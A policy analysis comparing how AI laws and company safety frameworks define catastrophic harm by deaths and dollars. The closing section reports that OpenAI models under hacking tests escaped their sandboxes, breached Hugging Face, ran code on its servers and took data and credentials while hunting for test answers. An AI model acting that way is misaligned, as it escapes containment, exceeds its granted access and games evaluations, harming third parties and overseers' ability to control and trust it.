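The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same causal wording, casualty count, dollar amount and single-incident rule as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes all three as consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of pathways includes fraud among the crimes, and California's law covers fraud as theft by "false pretense".

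| Bill or law | People | Money | Link to the developer or model | One incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million in damage | Caused or materially enabled | No |
| New York RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Caused or materially enabled, with a stricter test if another person did the harm | No |
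| California SB 53 in July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Materially contributes | Incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| California SB 53 as signed (September 2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Materially contributes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Materially contributes | Yes |

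Summaries of these laws tend to get details wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum gives California's count as 50 "or more", which changes the threshold by one person. California's own committee staff wrote of "more than 50 deaths", leaving out the injured. That error could matter much more, because chemical attacks and explosions often injure far more people than they kill.

Illinois differs from California mainly in what it requires of companies. Large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year, a requirement that California dropped. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's account of the bill, gives January 2028 as the start of the duty to publish a framework, a year after the Act takes effect. If the federal government adopts equivalent or stricter rules, Illinois can accept compliance with those instead, according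 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Europe's definition has no count

The EU AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which it defines without a number of deaths or dollars. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

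The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider the size of the training data, test results, or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. These criteria all describe the model or its market, so a company can find out whether the EU's rules apply to its model without estimating casualties.

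The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that developers must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes them with phrases such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. According to METR, it also calls for risk tiers based on what a model can do, so here too the measurable part is the capability.

The two approaches cover different harms. An influence campaign that distorted a national election without injuring anyone could be a systemic risk in Europe, but it would almost certainly fall outside California's law, since nobody died or lost property. The EU, however, doesn't help a company decide whether a chemical attack with 30 victims is large enough to count. Both the EU and California require companies to report some incidents that fall short of mass casualties. Under the AI Act, a death or serious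 harm to one person's health can be a "serious incident".

### OpenAI's second definition

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" for both sets of rules and defines it as foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm". Its examples include a model materially contributing to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" in one incident.

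OpenAI's phrase is close to California's wording but leaves out the injured. Suppose a model helps someone release chlorine at a concert, and 30 people die and 90 suffer permanent lung damage. Under the statute that is 120 casualties, well over the threshold of fifty, but under OpenAI's phrase only the 30 deaths count. OpenAI probably didn't mean to cover less than the law does. It writes "including" before the figures, so they are examples and not a minimum, and its introduction says that the document covers catastrophic risks as the California law defines them. The statute would prevail anyway, but an employee who worked only from the sentence with the figures would wrongly conclude that the concert attack fell below the threshold.

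The phrase "property damages or losses" could be broader than the wording of California's statute. It can mean damage to or loss of property, as in the statute, or property damage plus any other loss. On the second reading, a cyberattack that closed a port and cost $3 billion in trade would count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

OpenAI goes further than California in other places. It covers CBRN "attacks or accidents", while the statute covers help with a weapon. Its definition for cyberattacks includes making them easier for malicious people, as the EU Code does, so the hospital attack above would count if it was large enough. OpenAI also covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category it removed from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring a model after release will usually work better than testing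 it beforehand.

OpenAI uses "severe harm" in both of its frameworks, which is likely to confuse people. In the Preparedness Framework the term starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, while in the Frontier Governance Framework it includes an incident with 51 deaths. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in general terms, writing that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" because it is meant to advance the science of managing such risks and to reflect the company's evolving practices. That explains why OpenAI wants freedom to choose its own definition, but not why its threshold is so much higher than the legal one.

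The lower figure of 50 deaths also doesn't produce lower capability thresholds. In the compliance document, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. For biological weapons, Tier 2 covers models that give novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. This is almost word for word the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 matches the Critical threshold, and the cyberattack tiers match in the same way. If OpenAI had worked backwards from 50 deaths in one document and from thousands in the other, at least some of the descriptions would probably differ. For example, a model that could help an expert with a small chemical attack, but couldn't help a novice, might reach a threshold based on 50 deaths but not one based on thousands. That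 model would be in Tier 1, along with models that add almost nothing to what a search engine provides.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are new, and the company says most of them may change substantially. They depend on how well a model works alone and whether it can deceive the people who monitor it.

### Anthropic's compliance framework and its advice to Congress

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, and said it would use the framework to comply with that law and "other regulatory requirements". The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, with tiers of capability for each. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

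The announcement doesn't mention fifty people or a billion dollars. Anthropic leaves those figures to documents such as the compliance framework, in a footnote on catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy. So Anthropic has one document for risks on the scale of existential threats and another for risks that start at 51 casualties.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published proposals for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the US federal government. The main text defines catastrophic risk without figures, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to "significant death, injury, or damage". In a footnote, Anthropic recommends a definition "in line with" SB 53's, which includes figures.

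If Congress took this advice, the California figures could have much more legal effect than they do now. Anthropic's 2025 federal proposals were about transparency. The 2026 proposals add independent evaluators and options for a government agency to block or deter dangerous models. Under one option, the agency could act if an evaluation found that a model, with its safeguards in place, posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, and in extreme cases limits on access to models already in use. A risk of 51 casualties could in principle stop a release, much as a risk of "mass casualties" would have under SB 1047.

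Anthropic also limits this by listing four kinds of risk that developers would have to test for: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Chemical weapons aren't listed, so a nerve agent that could kill 200 people would be a catastrophic risk under the California-style definition, but the testing rules wouldn't cover it. For cyberattacks, the list is broader than California's because it doesn't require the model to act unsupervised.

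Anthropic recommends a figure to Congress but has declined to put one in its own policy, which is a little odd. The two positions are compatible, since courts need a clear threshold to apply a law, while a company can use its judgement in applying a voluntary policy. But Anthropic doesn't make that argument. It says only that its definition is consistent with existing state law, which is a good reason if the aim is to spare companies from having to follow differing rules. Congress would still be adopting a number that nobody has publicly justified.

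### Developers with other arrangements

xAI copied California's definition into its main framework in December 2025 and dropped it six months later, but the definition doesn't stop applying because a company leaves it out. If xAI counts as a large frontier developer, it still has to assess risks of that size, and any material change to its framework has to come with a published justification within 30 days.

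Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft define the gravest harms in words in their own frameworks. This is compatible with SB 53, which requires companies to describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. A capability threshold can do this without mentioning fifty casualties, but readers can't check whether the companies' wording matches the law's figures. DeepMind's new lower tier, for harm that is "significant but not severe", might naturally have covered events with 51 to a few hundred casualties, but DeepMind doesn't connect the tier to any law. Meta's outcomes include a "significant financial loss", which could mean roughly $1 billion or far less.

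### One document or two

OpenAI and Anthropic use the two kinds of document for different decisions, though the decisions overlap a good deal. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to decide which abilities to track, what safeguards a High or Critical model needs, and whether to halt development. It uses the compliance document to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the law's definitions, what to publish, and which incidents to report. Both documents apply to the release of a large new model. The Preparedness Framework could also cover a smaller model below the legal limits on computing power, because it doesn't depend on those limits.

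Having two documents helps a developer mainly in legal terms. Under SB 53, a company can face a penalty for breaking its own "frontier AI framework", which OpenAI has stated is its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's promises in the Preparedness Framework are probably not enforceable in the same way unless the compliance document repeats them. The same goes for Anthropic's promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy to delay its work in some circumstances. A company can therefore be more ambitious in its voluntary policy, because an unworkable promise there won't lead to a lawsuit. It can also rewrite that policy without having to publish a justification within 30 days, although Anthropic has usually given one.

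The same arrangement makes it harder to hold a company to its word. Anthropic said it welcomed SB 53 because the law ensures that companies can't quietly abandon their transparency practices under competitive pressure. Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It did so openly, and California couldn't have stopped it, but the law's rule on explaining changes applied only to the separate framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53.

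SB 53 also covers some statements in voluntary policies, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company claimed in its voluntary policy to test every model for help with nerve agents and didn't, the Attorney General could probably enforce that rule against it.

Having two documents also creates work for the developer, because staff have to keep them consistent. OpenAI will have to do so soon, since it has promised to change its Preparedness Framework and its compliance document still has tiers copied from the 2025 version. A company with a single framework avoids this work, but everything it writes there becomes enforceable. Its lawyers then have a reason to prefer "severe" to a number, because it is hard to prove that anyone has broken a promise about severe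 harm.

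## How far apart are the scales?

The table lists the definitions from the earlier sections, first the companies' own, then those from laws and outside proposals. A dash means the question doesn't apply because the definition gives no figure.

| Document | Date | People | Money | Do injuries count? | Single-incident rule? | Form of anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | December 2023 | "Many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic damage | Yes, as "severe harm" | No | Count for money, description for people |
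| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic damage | Yes, if grave | No | Count |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion, property damages or losses | Not mentioned | Yes | Count, as an example |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars, damage | No | Not stated | Count, as an example |
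| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | None | None | – | – | Undefined word |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | None | None | – | – | Description, plus a comparison with COVID-19 for novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind, versions 1.0 to 3.1 | May 2024 to April 2026 | None | None | – | – | Undefined word |
| Meta, both frameworks | 2025 and April 2026 | None | None | – | – | Description, with a list of outcomes |
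| xAI, drafts and first framework | February to August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion, damages | No | Not stated | Count |
| xAI, second framework | December 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, property | Yes, if serious | Yes | Count, from California's law |
| xAI, third framework | June 2026 | None | None | – | – | Description |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Magic | As of December 2025 | None | None | – | – | Description |
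| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | 2026 | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion, losses | Yes, separately | Yes | Count |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, damage | Unclear | No | Count for money, description for people |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion, money or property | Yes, if serious | No | Count |
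| California SB 53, draft | July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion, money or property | Yes, if serious | No, a "scheme" also counted | Count |
| California SB 53, as signed | September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, property | Yes, if serious | Yes | Count |
| RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, property | Yes, if serious | Yes | Count |
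| EU AI Act | 2024 | None | None | – | – | Description |
| Anthropic's proposals to Congress | June 2026 | SB 53's, in a footnote | SB 53's, in a footnote | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Description, with a count in the footnote |

### Forty times the people, two hundred times the money

OpenAI's definition refers to "thousands of people" and "hundreds of billions of dollars", which can naturally be read as at least 2,000 people and $200 billion. California's SB 53 starts just above 50 casualties and $1 billion. OpenAI's figures are therefore 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for dollars. OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework uses figures close to California's, so it differs from OpenAI's other definition by roughly the same amount.

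OpenAI's threshold for severe harm exceeds California's by much more in dollars than in casualties. It is 200 times as high in dollars ($200 billion against $1 billion) and 40 times as high in casualties (2,000 against 50).

### Dollars per casualty

Each definition that gives both a number of people harmed and an amount of money lost treats the two as equally severe. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied dollar value per person harmed.

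A benchmark for that rate is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. It usually raises the figure each year with prices and incomes, so the 2026 value is probably somewhat higher. Other agencies' estimates are generally similar. The comparisons below use $13 million but would look much the same at $11 million or $15 million.

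| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per casualty | Number of deaths worth the same as the money, at $13 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | 100 to 1,000 deaths | $1 billion | $1 million to $10 million | 77 |
| xAI in early 2025, RAISE Act as passed, SB 53 draft | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 77 |
| SB 53 as signed, and the laws that follow it | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 77 |
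| OpenAI's version 2 and Anthropic's 2023 example, read at their lowest | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | About 15,000 |

The death and dollar thresholds in California's final law imply a dollar figure per death about one and a half times the value of a statistical life, and those in its July draft about three quarters of it. Legislators don't appear to have calculated this, but an economist at a US agency would find the two thresholds roughly equivalent. OpenAI's thresholds imply nearly eight times the value of a statistical life.

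Because of that mismatch, OpenAI's definition covers some events and omits others that are worse by the benchmark. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would not count as severe harm, although at $13 million a death it is as bad as about 11,500 deaths. A poison release that kills 2,000 people and does little other damage would count, although the deaths are equivalent to only $26 billion in damage. The two thresholds would match if OpenAI lowered the money to about $26 billion or raised the casualties to about 15,000.

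The word "or" adds to the problem because deaths and dollars are counted separately. An attack that killed 1,500 people and cost $100 billion would fall below both of OpenAI's thresholds, yet its harm would total about $120 billion under the benchmark, more than four times that of the poison release. California's law has the same problem at lower thresholds. It would exclude an explosion that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property but include one that killed 51 and destroyed almost nothing. A company could avoid this by converting deaths into dollars and adding the two, but it would then have to publish a dollar value for a death.

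### Why the rate isn't a price on lives

The table's implied rate of $100 million per casualty for OpenAI is far above the value the US government places on a life, but it doesn't show that OpenAI values lives more highly. A high rate can result from either a low casualty threshold or a high dollar threshold. If OpenAI raised its dollar threshold to $1 trillion and left its casualty threshold unchanged, the implied rate would rise to $500 million per casualty, but the framework would cover fewer disasters. When California's legislators halved their casualty threshold from 100 to 50, the implied rate rose from $10 million to $20 million, and the law covered more events that kill people.

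An agency uses the value of a statistical life to decide whether to spend a given sum to prevent a given number of expected deaths. OpenAI uses its figures to decide which risks its framework should cover, and never has to choose between $100 million and one life. A company might set the dollar figure high relative to deaths because people can rebuild factories and insurers can pay claims, but nobody can undo a death. That is a defensible reason, although OpenAI hasn't given it.

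The benchmark is less suited to disasters because economists derive it from small reductions in risk spread over many people, such as those from making a road slightly safer. Many people would pay more to prevent one disaster that kills 2,000 than to prevent 2,000 separate fatal accidents, partly because a disaster can destroy a whole town or frighten a country. They could reasonably treat 2,000 deaths at once as worse than a $26 billion loss.

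### How much the answer moves

The $100 million figure depends on reading both of OpenAI's phrases at the bottom of their range. "Thousands" could also mean 9,000, and "hundreds of billions" could mean $900 billion. The implied dollars per casualty are then:

| | $200 billion | $900 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **2,000 people** | $100 million | $450 million |
| **9,000 people** | $22 million | $100 million |

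The highest rate, in dollars per person, is about 20 times the lowest. Using 9,000 people and $200 billion gives almost the same rate as California's SB 53, which removes most of the mismatch. The gap from SB 53 also varies, from 40 to 180 times for people and from 200 to 900 times for money.

The low readings are still the most natural, because in ordinary English a company that says it will act on harm to thousands of people has promised to act at 2,000. But under OpenAI's framework, an employee could take "thousands" to mean "many thousands" and exclude an attack on 3,000 people without breaking any stated rule.

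Suppose an attack gravely injures four people for each one it kills. It would pass California's threshold at about 10 deaths, because 10 dead and 41 injured make 51 casualties, and reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm at 400 deaths. The gap between the two thresholds is still 40-fold because both count the injured, though it would be wider if OpenAI's "grave" injury is stricter than California's "serious" injury. Definitions that count only deaths are much further from California's in this case. The attack would reach xAI's old threshold of 100 deaths at 500 casualties, which is ten times California's figure rather than twice.

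Counting injuries also weakens the finding that California's two figures are roughly equivalent. If we assume, for illustration, that a grave injury counts as a tenth of a death, 50 casualties in this attack count as 14 deaths, or about $180 million. California's $1 billion is more than five times that. OpenAI's 2,000 casualties count as 560 deaths, or about $7 billion, and its $200 billion is about 27 times that. So the legal figures match well only for attacks in which most of the victims die. A nerve agent or an explosion that injures many more people than it kills can meet the casualty threshold while doing far less harm, by this measure, than the dollar threshold requires.

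The 200-fold gap compares two different kinds of loss, since California counts property damage and OpenAI counts economic damage in general. If an attack on factories cost the economy $10 for every dollar of equipment it destroyed, $1 billion of property damage would mean a total loss of $10 billion, and OpenAI's $200 billion would be only 20 times as high. Measured in total losses, California's rate would then be $200 million per casualty, twice OpenAI's.

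OpenAI's definition generally requires a much bigger disaster than California's law does, but it covers some economic disasters that the law leaves out. For example, an attack that cost a country $250 billion in lost output, destroyed $600 million of equipment and hurt no one would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition but would not meet California's threshold.

### The British scale

Governments have published severity scales for much longer than AI companies have. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) rates emergencies that could hit the country, from rail accidents to pandemics, on five levels of impact, with example figures for deaths, casualties and cost at each level. The last column below is calculated from the lowest values in each row.

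| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost | Pounds per death at the bottom of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

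These figures haven't changed since the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023). The government published a new edition in July 2026. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps the five levels and describes catastrophic risks in words, as having "large numbers of casualties and fatalities, and high economic costs".

An attack that killed 51 people would be moderate on the British scale, and so would damage of $1 billion, since it comes to a little less than £1 billion. The two figures in SB 53 therefore match on this scale too, at least when the casualties are deaths. Harm just over the law's threshold for "catastrophic" would be two levels below catastrophic on the British scale. xAI's old threshold of 100 deaths is also moderate, as is the nerve agent attack in the Tarn example, which would kill perhaps 200.

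OpenAI's figures are both in the top level. Two thousand deaths is about twice that level's minimum for deaths, while $200 billion is more than ten times its minimum in dollars.

OpenAI's dollar figure is far too high for its casualties by the value of a statistical life, but it is about what one would expect from the British scale. At the upper levels of that scale, each step up multiplies the deaths by about five and the money by about ten, so the implied pounds per death rise with the size of the disaster. Scaling California's definition up by 2.3 steps would multiply its deaths by about 40 and its money by about 200, which gives almost exactly OpenAI's figures. This is probably a coincidence, as nothing suggests that either California or OpenAI used the register.

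The two scales also cover populations of different sizes. The register mainly rates effects inside the UK, which has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so 1,000 deaths there are proportionally equal to about 5,000 in the US. OpenAI's framework covers harm anywhere in the world, so 2,000 casualties is a lower threshold for OpenAI than it would be for a single country.

British officials score each emergency on seven dimensions. Besides deaths and money, these include the disruption of essential services, environmental damage and harm to the country's international relations. In 2026 the government raised its rating for a failure of the water supply to catastrophic, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than expected. An AI developer that used OpenAI's or California's figures would have to convert weeks without running water into casualties or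 dollars to decide whether an attack on the water system counted. It would be easy to estimate the cost of closed businesses, but harder to estimate how many patients would die because hospitals had to turn them away.

The register's top level has no upper limit, so a chemical attack that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed 500,000 would both be rated catastrophic. OpenAI's definition has no upper limit either, and covers both 2,000 grave injuries and millions of deaths.

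The register covers only acute risks, meaning events that need an emergency response, and leaves out harms that build up over time. In 2023 the government put UK deaths from infections that resist treatment at 7,600 a year, and the cost of serious and organised crime at at least £37 billion a year. Both are well above the minimum for a catastrophic emergency. California's single-incident rule excludes harm of this kind in much the same way. The British government assesses slow-moving risks in a separate process, and by 2025 its list of them included fraud and the use of AI, but SB 53 has no separate process for the harms its definition leaves out.

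## Which harms fall just below the lines?

Past disasters make the definitions easier to compare. None of the six below involved AI, and the table considers only their size, leaving out the rules about how a model has to contribute. The loss estimates come from organizations that counted different things, so small differences between them mean little.

| Event | People | Estimated loss | OpenAI's severe harm: thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | California's law: more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property | Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case: 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or over $1 billion |
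|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway sarin attack, 1995 | 13 dead, about 5,500 seen in hospital | No agreed figure | No | Yes, narrowly | Yes, if mild cases count |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 ill | Over $1 billion (FBI) | No | Perhaps, on money | Perhaps, on money |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2,977 victims dead, thousands injured | $33–36 billion in New York City (New York Fed) | Yes, on deaths | Yes | Yes |
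| NotPetya malware, 2017 | No confirmed deaths | About $10 billion (White House) | No | Probably, on money | Yes |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No confirmed deaths | $5.4 billion for large US companies alone (the insurer Parametrix) | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack, 2025 | None | £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | No | Probably not | Yes |

Of the six events, only September 11 counts as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, because of its death toll. The loss in New York was about a sixth of $200 billion. The results would have been the same for all six events under Anthropic's 2023 example. None of them comes near the scale of COVID-19, which Anthropic now uses as its comparison for novel weapons.

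NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine and which spread worldwide, is probably the costliest cyberattack on record. Its damage would have to be twenty times greater to reach $200 billion. OpenAI can track cyberattacks anyway because its severity criterion requires a plausible scenario rather than a precedent. The same reasoning applies to chemical weapons. Members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released impure sarin on five Tokyo trains by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. A purer agent and a better way of spreading it could have killed far more people, so a threat model has to include that scenario too.

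The Tokyo attack's casualty count also depends on which injuries are "serious". Many of the 5,500 people who went to hospital were frightened rather than poisoned. Doctors classed 17 patients as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill. If only the first two groups were seriously injured, the attack narrowly passes California's threshold. If the moderately ill count as well, it passes about twenty times over, but the total is about half of 2,000 casualties, the natural minimum under OpenAI's definition. The example in OpenAI's compliance document counts only deaths, and the attack's 13 deaths are far short of 50.

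The anthrax letters are harder to classify. The sender mailed them in two batches about three weeks apart, and five people died. Most of the cost came from decontaminating post offices and government buildings. A company applying California's definition would have to decide whether the cost of cleaning a building counts as damage to property, and whether two batches of letters are one incident. New York juries faced a question like the second one after September 11, and gave different answers for different insurers on whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one occurrence or two.

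California's dollar figure covers only property, so the type of loss matters in the three computer failures. NotPetya wiped machines beyond recovery, and the drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, although part of that was for lost business. The CrowdStrike outage stopped flights and hospital appointments but destroyed little. At Jaguar Land Rover, production stopped for about five weeks, and much of the loss fell on parts suppliers. These last two failures each cost more than $1 billion, mostly in lost trade, so neither clearly meets the legal definition.

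The table has no column for frameworks that define severe harm in words, because their definitions can be read in more than one way. DeepMind could put the Tokyo attack in either of its two tiers, and Meta's framework would cover all three computer failures or none, depending on which of its definitions takes priority.

### Harms that never arrive as one event

Some harms are larger than the events in the table and still don't count, because of how they happen.

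The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses from online crime in 2024, mostly from fraud. That is more than sixteen times California's $1 billion threshold, but California counts only damage from a single incident, and these losses came from about 860,000 complaints averaging some $19,000 each. OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions of dollars" has no single-incident rule, but $16.6 billion is only a twelfth of even $200 billion. Criminals also committed most of this fraud without AI, so the losses a model added would be smaller still. Among the large developers, only Meta lists large-scale fraud in its framework as an outcome to prevent.

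Deaths linked to chatbots occur one at a time. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and in any such case it is hard to establish what the person would have done otherwise. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't imply that ChatGPT made anyone worse, and it may have helped many of them. But with that many people at risk, even a rare bad effect could add up to hundreds of deaths over several years. Each death would be a separate incident, so together they would not meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

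The harm from sexual images made without consent can't readily be counted in deaths or dollars. Regulators in several countries opened inquiries in January 2026 after users of xAI's Grok made sexualised pictures of real women and children. The victims suffered humiliation and fear, and some may have lost work, but few would have had an injury or property loss that fits the legal categories, so the harm would fall below the lines even with a million victims. Of the frameworks METR compared, Cohere's comes closest to this subject, because it includes child sexual exploitation.

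Slow economic effects could easily be large enough to count as severe harm, but other parts of the definitions tend to exclude them. US employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so a 2% fall caused by automation would cost workers over $200 billion a year, a loss on the scale of OpenAI's definition. It might not count as "damage", though, since employers and customers would gain some of what workers lost. It would also probably fail OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because wages fall over years and governments can respond with taxes, benefits and training. Anthropic's first policy excluded such effects by covering only direct damage. The gradual weakening of trust in elections or courts falls outside the definitions for similar reasons, and no one has a good way to put a dollar value on it.

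### Manipulation leaves one framework and enters another

Persuasion was one of the four categories OpenAI tracked in its 2023 framework. A model reached the Critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in the other three categories but Medium in persuasion, one level below a rating that would have blocked its release.

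In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. It wrote that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops labels showing where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject. In the meantime it would rely on its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, along with bans on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying and investigations of influence operations. Fortune reported that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release and would watch how people used them afterwards.

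OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. Severity is the most likely, given the reference to the definition of severe harm. A campaign that swung a national election could matter more than a chemical attack with 2,000 casualties, but it might kill nobody, and its cost in dollars would be very hard to estimate. Persuasion could also fail the "net new" criterion, since states ran large propaganda campaigns long before 2021. It is less obvious that persuasion fails the "measurable" criterion, because OpenAI had been measuring it.

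An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought the change reasonable. He said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon, and that terms of service could deal with misuse. A model that scores highly on a persuasion test might also do some good, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot got people to question conspiracy theories.

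Critics objected to OpenAI's decision on persuasion for different reasons. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI from doing its share.

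Bogen's objection seems the strongest of these, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous persuasion is. GPT-4o's rating suggests that OpenAI's models were advancing fastest towards a level with consequences in the persuasion category. That doesn't show that OpenAI removed the category for this reason, and the severity criterion is enough to explain the removal.

Five months later Google DeepMind did the reverse, adding a critical level for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with additional expected harm "at severe scale". DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep working on ways to measure the risk.

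OpenAI and DeepMind both made severity a condition but came to opposite conclusions, probably in large part because they define severity differently. OpenAI has to express the harm from a manipulated election in casualties or dollars, which is nearly impossible, while DeepMind only has to judge that it would be severe. The companies also disagree about testing. DeepMind thinks it can identify a dangerous level of ability in advance, while OpenAI expects to learn more by watching what users do.

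When OpenAI dropped persuasion, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice had also made testing for such risks voluntary, and some members of the European Parliament complained. The final Code covered harmful manipulation and made assessment of it compulsory. In May 2026 OpenAI accordingly included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

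OpenAI's position had hardly changed, though. In the new document, it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is "exploratory" because manipulation is a new area of systemic risk, an odd reason given that the company had tracked persuasion since 2023. It still prefers to monitor models after release, and does not describe a level of manipulative ability at which it would withhold a model.

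### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards off. The models were supposed to stay in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), groups of agents exploited flaws in the company's internal software to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and collected passwords and other credentials. Many already had the answer they needed but had wrongly inferred that the test would also check how they found it, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

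The damage was small for such a deep breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models, datasets or software that the public downloads. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, changed credentials and hired outside investigators. It was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data, and it gave no figure for the cost.

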